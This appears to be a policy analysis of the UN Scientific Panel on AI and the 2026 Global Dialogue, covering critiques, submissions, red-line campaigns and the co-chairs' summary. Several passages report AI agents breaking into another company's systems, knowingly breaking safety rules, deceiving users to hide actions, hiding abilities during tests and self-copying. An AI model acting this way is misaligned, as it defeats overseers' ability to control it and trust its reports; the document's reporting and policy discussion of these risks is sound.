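The fullest criticism appeared in the online magazine Tech Policy Press a week after the report was published. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the Panel had asked the public to trust it without showing how it protected itself from companies and states. Virginia Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

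The critics have a strong case on industry. The UN requires members to disclose their interests, but the report contains no declarations from individual members. It lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, but does not include the amounts or conditions of their donations. The critics wanted the Panel to publish full declarations and to have a standing committee that could exclude members from work where they had a conflict of interest. They did not claim that anyone had captured the Panel.

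The critics were less convincing when they said it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's findings, as governments can at the IPCC. The resolution gives them no such power, and the Panel stated that it had "full discretion" over the content. The critics had a better point about the Panel's secretariat, which belongs to a UN office with its own policy aims. They suggested firmly separating the two and replacing separate national donations with pooled funding.

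Tucker and colleagues also accused the Panel of smoothing over disagreement it was supposed to record. This is true of loss of control, where the Panel presented no range of views even though experts disagree sharply, but not of economics, where it set out forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and explained some of the reasons. The critics wanted the Panel to state how confident it was in each finding and explain how it treated minority opinions. This would have been particularly useful for the claims about loss of control, which are among the most serious in the report and have some of the weakest references.

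Another complaint was that the Panel had put advanced AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. Advanced AI is prominent in the report, but catastrophic risk takes up little space. The Panel gave whole sections to human rights, children, languages and the economy, while loss of control is one of nine points in the section on agents.

The Panel's definition of AI described AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and that policies based on the report could repeat the omission. Joanna Bryson had made a similar objection in 2024 to the Advisory Body's interim report.

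The Panel does not appear to have published a reply to any of these critics. Ressa had addressed some of the same concerns on 19 June, after the European Union asked how the Panel handled conflicts of interest and scientific disagreements. She said members served as individuals and that any of them could challenge the wording or refuse to support it, and "that dissent stays visible". Dissent may be visible to other members, but the published report does not record who disagreed or about what. She did not explain what happens when a member's employer has an interest in a finding.

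### Work since July

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to loss of control in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel had not included this subject among the examples of future briefs it listed in July, so it seems to have chosen the subject in response to the incident.

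The brief defined loss of control, which the July report had not done. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

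The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. Better security might have prevented this incident, but the Panel doubted that today's safeguards would still work against agents that could understand and plan around them. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would remain controllable.

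Three of the earlier critics, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), thought this was too lenient on OpenAI. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argued that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model, and they wanted more emphasis on legal liability. Both explanations can be true, since a company can be at fault for failing to contain a system that also behaved in ways the company did not intend. Liability would give companies a reason to take more care, but they would still need a way to train an agent to follow safety rules.

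In the brief, the Panel also gives a kind of early warning. States had removed that task from the drafts of both the Compact and the resolution, but the United Nations now describes the Panel as an "early-warning system".

A second brief, on helping countries develop their AI capacity, followed in November. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. It also found that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

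The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans further briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. Its first full annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* web page. The Panel has promised "structured consultations" and closer contact with scientists as it prepares that report, but it does not appear to have announced how outside organisations can contribute.

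## Submissions to the first Global Dialogue, 2026

The Global Dialogue, unlike the Scientific Panel, invited submissions from outside organisations before it met. The call closed on 30 April 2026, and the meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Some organisations asked for tougher measures than those in most earlier submissions, such as compulsory reporting by AI developers and verification built into computer chips. The co-chairs' summary, published in September, lists four areas of convergence, none of which mentions loss of control, catastrophic risk or red lines.

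### The call for inputs

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened the call to governments, civil society, universities and technical experts, according to CADE. The form began with questions about the submitter, including its region and type of organisation. The OECD (2026), for example, gave its type as international organisation and its region as "Global".

Nine main questions followed, each with a limit of 300 words, so a complete reply could run to 2,700 words. CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces them. The UN asked:

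- what outcomes would make the first Dialogue a success
- which of the seven themes in resolution 79/325 were most urgent (submitters could choose up to four)
- whether those themes left anything out
- how the Dialogue could advance international cooperation
- which existing initiatives it should build on
- how different groups could contribute, and in what format
- whose voices were missing from discussions of AI governance
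- which new ways of running the meeting might work
- which existing policies or practices were good examples.

None of the questions was about severe risk, and three were largely about the meeting's format or who should take part. An organisation worried about loss of control could raise it under the third question or argue that it belonged to an existing theme.

Choosing a theme was awkward for organisations concerned about loss of control, which involves both safety and oversight. The co-chairs had grouped the seven themes into four clusters for discussion. They put "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI with making different countries' rules compatible, and "robust human oversight" in another cluster with human rights, so these organisations had to follow two discussions. In the human rights cluster, delegates were also more likely to think of oversight as the review of individual decisions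 than as the ability to shut a system down.

The UN probably received about 1,600 contributions. That figure comes from a video shown at the opening, though the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* garbles it as "over 50 1,600 written contributions". If 1,600 is right, the Dialogue attracted about nine times as many submissions as the Global Digital Compact did in 2023. At full length they would come to more than four million words. Few people in the UN can have read more than a fraction of them, so a request that hundreds of organisations shared was much more likely to be noticed than an original one. According to the United Nations, the Dialogue's website has a page for all the submissions and another for "insights" drawn from them.

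In their published replies to the first question, organisations had different ideas of success. The OECD wanted the Dialogue to build on existing work and help make national approaches compatible. CCIA (2026), the association of computer and communications companies, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for a focused agenda grounded in international law, including human rights law, and for close links with the UN's human rights office. The Global South Alliance (2026) was the most demanding of the four because it wanted governments to agree on definitions of AI red lines.

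### The Centre for Future Generations' submission

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued in its submission that disputes between states and technology companies, and between the United States and China, both involve what it called the "ungoverned transfer of autonomy from humans" to opaque systems. It wanted governments to ask how much each AI system does by itself and whether any rule covers that.

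CFG's main tool for this is the "autonomy gap", the difference between the autonomy the law allows a system and the autonomy it has in practice. Suppose the law lets a bank use AI to recommend loan decisions as long as an employee makes them. If the employee approves every recommendation within seconds, the system is in effect deciding alone, and there is a gap. CFG wanted governments to report on such gaps every year, much as they report on human rights in the UN's Universal Periodic Review, and wanted a public registry of the findings.

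CFG called the gap measurable but gave no unit or scale. Its evidence was its own Enforcement Tracker, a database of public enforcement actions under EU digital laws. The bank in the example would appear there only after a regulator had noticed the problem, so the tracker would miss gaps that nobody polices. CFG also had an interest in the proposal, since it recommended its own method or tracker in most of its answers.

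CFG also made requests that are more relevant to the most advanced systems. It wanted the Dialogue to require leading developers to submit data on their systems' capabilities and autonomy, much as companies file financial reports. "Voluntary commitments are not enough," it wrote. The Dialogue cannot compel companies to do anything, so national governments would have to pass the necessary laws. If they did, the data could fill a serious gap in the Panel's evidence, because the Panel has no right to see developers' unpublished information.

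CFG also promoted "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which are verification features built into AI chips. The chips would keep a tamper-evident record of each training run, which a neutral inspector could examine. CFG compared this to the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites.

In 2024, the 17 researchers suggested that states agree in advance to pause AI development at certain thresholds, but they left open how each state would know whether the others had paused. Chip records of training runs could partly solve this problem if the thresholds were amounts of computing power. They would be much less useful for thresholds of capability, since a model's danger depends on more than the computing power used to train it. Chips sold before the change would also presumably not keep these records.

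CFG also complained in its reply that a handful of companies control the supply of AI hardware. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, ASML is the only supplier of one type of machine needed to make them, and Nvidia has most of the market for AI processors. This concentration is an advantage for chip-level verification, because a few companies could build the feature into nearly every new chip.

CFG proposed connecting the testing methods of national AI safety institutes to UN reporting, since the UN cannot test advanced models itself. Britain's institute already tests some models before release, under agreements with the developers. The zero draft of the Compact had given such institutes a place in the Dialogue, but negotiators removed the reference. CFG's proposal would have restored some of the institutes' role.

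It also asked for a reporting line to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, on the grounds that people are handing autonomy to machines fastest in defence. That request had little chance, because resolution 79/325 limits the Dialogue to non-military AI.

CFG was founded to represent future generations, but it wrote little about catastrophe. Its submission does not contain the words "catastrophic", "existential", "extinction" or "loss of control". CFG came closest to the subject when it argued that each transfer of autonomy to AI makes the next one easier, because once an office has reorganised its work around an AI system, its staff may no longer know how to do without it. CFG asked the Dialogue to commission a note on whether future generations could reverse today's choices, and to create a permanent rapporteur to speak for them.

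This describes a gradual loss of control, in which people give up decisions one at a time and no AI system has to resist them. Governments can already see something like it in schools and offices, so it is probably easier to raise at the UN than a model that evades shutdown. But a government that looked only for gradual dependence would be badly prepared for a sudden loss of control. For example, an audit of how a bank uses its software would not reveal whether an advanced model could copy itself to other computers.

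### Facts for delegations and an event in Geneva

The Future of Life Institute published a short document for delegations, *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), on 23 June, almost eight weeks after the deadline for submissions. It contains no policy requests to compare with a later UN text. The institute wrote only that it looked forward to states' leadership in "shaping the trajectory of AI towards a better path".

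The fact sheet follows the Dialogue's four clusters, and its facts on advanced AI are under safety:

- AI agents could complete software tasks that would take a human programmer almost 17 hours, with a success rate of 50%. Two years earlier the figure was about 10 minutes.
- The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fivefold each year.
- Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company's engineers produced.
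- There were at least 44 documented cases of AI agents acting against a user's intention. In 25 of them the agent used deception to hide what it had done, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

The last item is the most relevant to loss of control and also the hardest to interpret. The fact sheet does not give the number of tasks the 44 cases came from, so a delegate could not tell whether such behaviour was common or very rare. But the cases show that agents sometimes hide their actions, so a simple promise of "human oversight" looks inadequate.

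Much of the fact sheet covers other subjects. In the section on human rights, the institute reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. In the section on AI divides, it reported that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power. The only reference to "extreme large-scale risks" is in the institute's description of itself.

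Leaving out policy may have been sensible. A diplomat can repeat a figure in a speech without endorsing the organisation that supplied it, but needs their government's approval to call for a treaty. The drawback is that the same figures support opposite conclusions. A government that learns that AI agents' abilities are doubling every four months might decide to restrict the agents or to spend more on building its own.

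The Simon Institute and Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance co-hosted an event alongside the Dialogue, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Xue Lan, who heads the Tsinghua institute, spoke there about the long history of international scientific cooperation on AI and argued that science depends on openness. The partnership could help the Simon Institute achieve its aims, since red lines for advanced AI would achieve little without China.

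### Two kinds of red line

The Future Society put much of its effort into a campaign outside the consultation. In September 2025 it helped launch the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The Simon Institute had asked for red lines in the Compact in 2024, but the campaign added a deadline. Its supporters warned that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively, and that people would find it "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control" over AI in the coming years. They also listed engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights as risks.

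The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on discussions in Athens in 2025 about which AI risks might be considered unacceptable. The organisation argued that some "applications, capabilities and behaviors" are unacceptable anywhere because they could cause large-scale, irreversible harm to society.

Human rights groups also wanted red lines, and put the request to the Dialogue itself. The Global South Alliance defined them as boundaries around applications and practices that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, democracy and the well-being of society. Three days before the meeting, Global Partners Digital (2026) called for enforceable red lines against systems that "undermine autonomy and reduce individuals to objects of control". It wanted the co-chairs to include red lines in the Dialogue's official outcome and continue the work between meetings.

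After the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance and the Global Digital Rights Coalition, published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked the co-chairs to write specific prohibitions into their summary, as CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* explains. Their list overlaps with The Future Society's:

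| Subject | Prohibitions the five coalitions wanted | Headings in The Future Society's report |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and scoring | Biometric mass surveillance and social scoring | "Human rights & justice" |
| Manipulation | Manipulative AI design | Large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety |
| Armed force | AI applications that use lethal force | Lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation |
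| Weapons of mass destruction | AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Cyberattacks | Not listed | Cyber vulnerabilities and offensive capabilities |
| Critical infrastructure | Not listed | Autonomous control of infrastructure |
| Loss of control | Not listed | A heading of its own |

The two groups agree on more than the usual contrast between "present harms" and "future risks" suggests. Both include manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, the latter a central concern of organisations that worry about catastrophe. The coalitions also called their red lines "precautionary", and the 17 researchers had tried to make precaution a guiding principle in 2024.

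The remaining differences affect enforcement. Most of the human rights groups' red lines prohibit particular uses of AI. A court can establish whether a police force ran face recognition on a crowd and hold the person who ordered it responsible. Safety organisations also want to prohibit certain capabilities and behaviours, such as a model copying itself without permission. A company could cross that line in its own laboratory before anyone used the model. Somebody would have to test the model to find out, and the model might hide the ability during the test.

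The two kinds of red line would also have different opponents. A ban on mass surveillance would restrict many governments, including some with no advanced AI industry, while a ban on dangerous capabilities would mainly restrict a few companies and the countries where they operate. A campaign for both bans would have more supporters, but it would have to overcome both sets of opponents in a forum that works by consensus.

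The organisations rarely campaign together. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI governance published between July and October 2026. In the largest, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies addressed the US government. Another, on human rights, had 84 signatories, mainly academics, civil society organisations and technical experts from the global South. All four letters called for independent oversight of AI, but few people signed more than one, which Pielemeier saw as a serious lack of coordination. He is not a neutral observer, because he runs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind the human rights letter. However, the small overlap in signatures is easy to check.

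As of early December 2026, less than a month before the campaign's deadline, governments do not appear close to agreeing on red lines. The Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027. In a September speech to the General Assembly, President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). An agreement without the United States would leave out many of the companies whose systems most worry the campaigners.

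Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, brought a narrower version of the idea to the Security Council the same week. At a high-level meeting on 23 September, he proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted systems for states to assess the most advanced AI. Both human rights and safety groups want this red line, which would prohibit a use of AI.

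Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, told the same meeting that loss of control was one of three major threats, along with catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power. He called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also wanted rapid incident reporting. The Simon Institute had asked for compatible reporting standards in 2023 and Apollo Research for an international database in 2024, and neither got what it wanted. Altman's support could make the idea easier for governments to accept, though companies may prefer a reporting system they help to design.

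### A proposed compact on extreme risks

Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched a 90-page report elsewhere in Geneva on the day the Dialogue opened. *The Essential Convergence* (2026) proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which is separate from the Global Digital Compact.

The group is much more direct than CFG about severe risk. It is concerned with dangers such as cyber escalation, biological threats and the loss of human control, according to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026). It argues that these need a different kind of governance because their consequences could be irreversible.

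The Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) and the ICT4Peace Foundation co-hosted the proposal's launch with the think tank. The announced speakers included Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign to ban landmines, and Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026). GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) describes the aim as a practical framework for cooperation "before a major crisis compels action".

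The organisers took landmines, arms control and ozone protection as possible models. The landmine ban encourages campaigners because smaller states and charities achieved it without the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined. It suits AI less well because landmines were in use in dozens of countries, so each new member reduced the danger, while a treaty on advanced AI without the United States and China would cover very few of the most capable systems. The ozone agreement is a better model in this respect because the main producers of the harmful chemicals took part.

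The Strategic Foresight Group believes that the major powers are already converging on safeguards. Several governments have tried safety tests before release, transparency rules and procedures for responding to incidents. This similarity could make negotiations easier. But it is weaker evidence of agreement than the report's title suggests, because two governments can require the same tests at home and still refuse to let foreign inspectors see the results.

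ICT4Peace reports that the heads of major humanitarian and civil society organisations announced at the launch that they would help advance the recommendations. Their support could lead governments to consider the idea, but only governments can negotiate a compact. As of December 2026, the compact still appears to be a think tank's proposal, with no formal negotiations under way.

### What the co-chairs concluded

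CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations attended the Dialogue. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at over 4,200 people.

The Dialogue included a session on safety. Shortly before the meeting, one of the people leading the session wrote in Tech Policy Press, in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, that the Geneva meeting should produce a commitment to "rigorous, inclusive scientific consensus-building". This would involve connecting separate efforts, such as the British-funded report on AI safety and a forthcoming one from the global South. This goal is more modest than red lines or inspections, and it suits a forum that cannot make binding decisions.

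The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Their central findings are the four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI is promising for development and innovation, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
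- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so poorer countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children from harm, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

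These four points correspond closely to the Dialogue's four clusters, except that the fourth does not mention safety. The safety cluster covered both "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and the compatibility of different countries' approaches, and the fourth point keeps only the compatibility. The points also omit "robust human oversight", which states had accepted in resolution 79/325. Their only general reference to danger is the phrase about weighing opportunities against risks.

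The table below compares the main requests with the four points. "Absent" means the co-chairs did not include the request among the areas of convergence, though individual delegations may have supported it during the discussions.

| Request | Made by | Areas of convergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert group on common methods for auditing AI | CFG | "Interoperable approaches" in general | Absent |
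| A public registry of autonomy gaps | CFG | None | Absent |
| Compulsory data from leading developers | CFG | None | Absent |
| Links between AI safety institutes and UN reporting | CFG | None | Absent |
| Chip-level verification | CFG | None | Absent |
| Agreed definitions of red lines | Global South Alliance | None | Absent |
| Red lines in the Dialogue's official outcome | Global Partners Digital | None | Absent |
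| Specific prohibitions, including on AI that increases biological threats | Five civil society coalitions | None | Absent |
| An agenda grounded in international law, including human rights law | Global Digital Rights Coalition | Human rights throughout the AI life cycle | Partly adopted |
| More coherence among AI governance processes | Global Digital Rights Coalition | "Greater coherence and complementarity" | Adopted |
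| Compatible approaches to governance | OECD | "Interoperable approaches" | Adopted |
| Industry on an equal footing with governments | CCIA | Engagement with many groups, but no equal status | Partly adopted |

The co-chairs included none of the requests for new obligations or prohibitions, whether from safety organisations or human rights groups. Human rights groups had more success with general language, which the resolution already contained. The requests that the co-chairs reflected fully were about coordination, which hardly anyone opposes.

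The co-chairs listed human rights as an area of convergence, but EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements that the G77 and China, Türkiye and Japan made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI governance to follow human rights law. The co-chairs may have relied on other speeches, or treated the absence of objections as agreement.

The co-chairs could therefore have included a sentence on keeping AI under human control, which was just as well established in earlier UN texts. They may have left it out because few delegations emphasised it. The same analysis found that the statements contained little about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace and security. Universal access to AI was the recurring theme, and the one most likely to lead to commitments.

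António Guterres stressed child protection in his opening speech, and the Center on International Cooperation describes it as one of the summary's most prominent themes. The subject did well in this setting because the victims already exist, no government defends the harm, and the remedies do not require the leading AI countries to give anything up. Loss of control, which the Panel had warned of only days before the meeting, has none of these advantages.

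### Preparations for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in May 2027, immediately before or after a UN forum on science and technology for development. The United Nations expects the Panel's next annual report to inform the Dialogue. The new co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea.

Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors, who only had to summarise a discussion. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first co-chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities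 and institutional forms of AI governance".

These consultations are probably a better opportunity for organisations concerned with severe risks than the first Dialogue. Governments will be agreeing on wording, so a supportive delegation could propose a specific sentence on loss of control and cite the Panel's findings. Other delegations could block it just as easily, and after Trump's speech the United States may oppose anything that resembles international control. Governments would more easily accept a request for the Panel to study possible red lines than a request to adopt them.

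In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, the Global Times reported. The five civil society coalitions want more chances to take part before May, and have encouraged the co-chairs and the UN Secretariat to consult a wider range of groups at the Internet Governance Forum.
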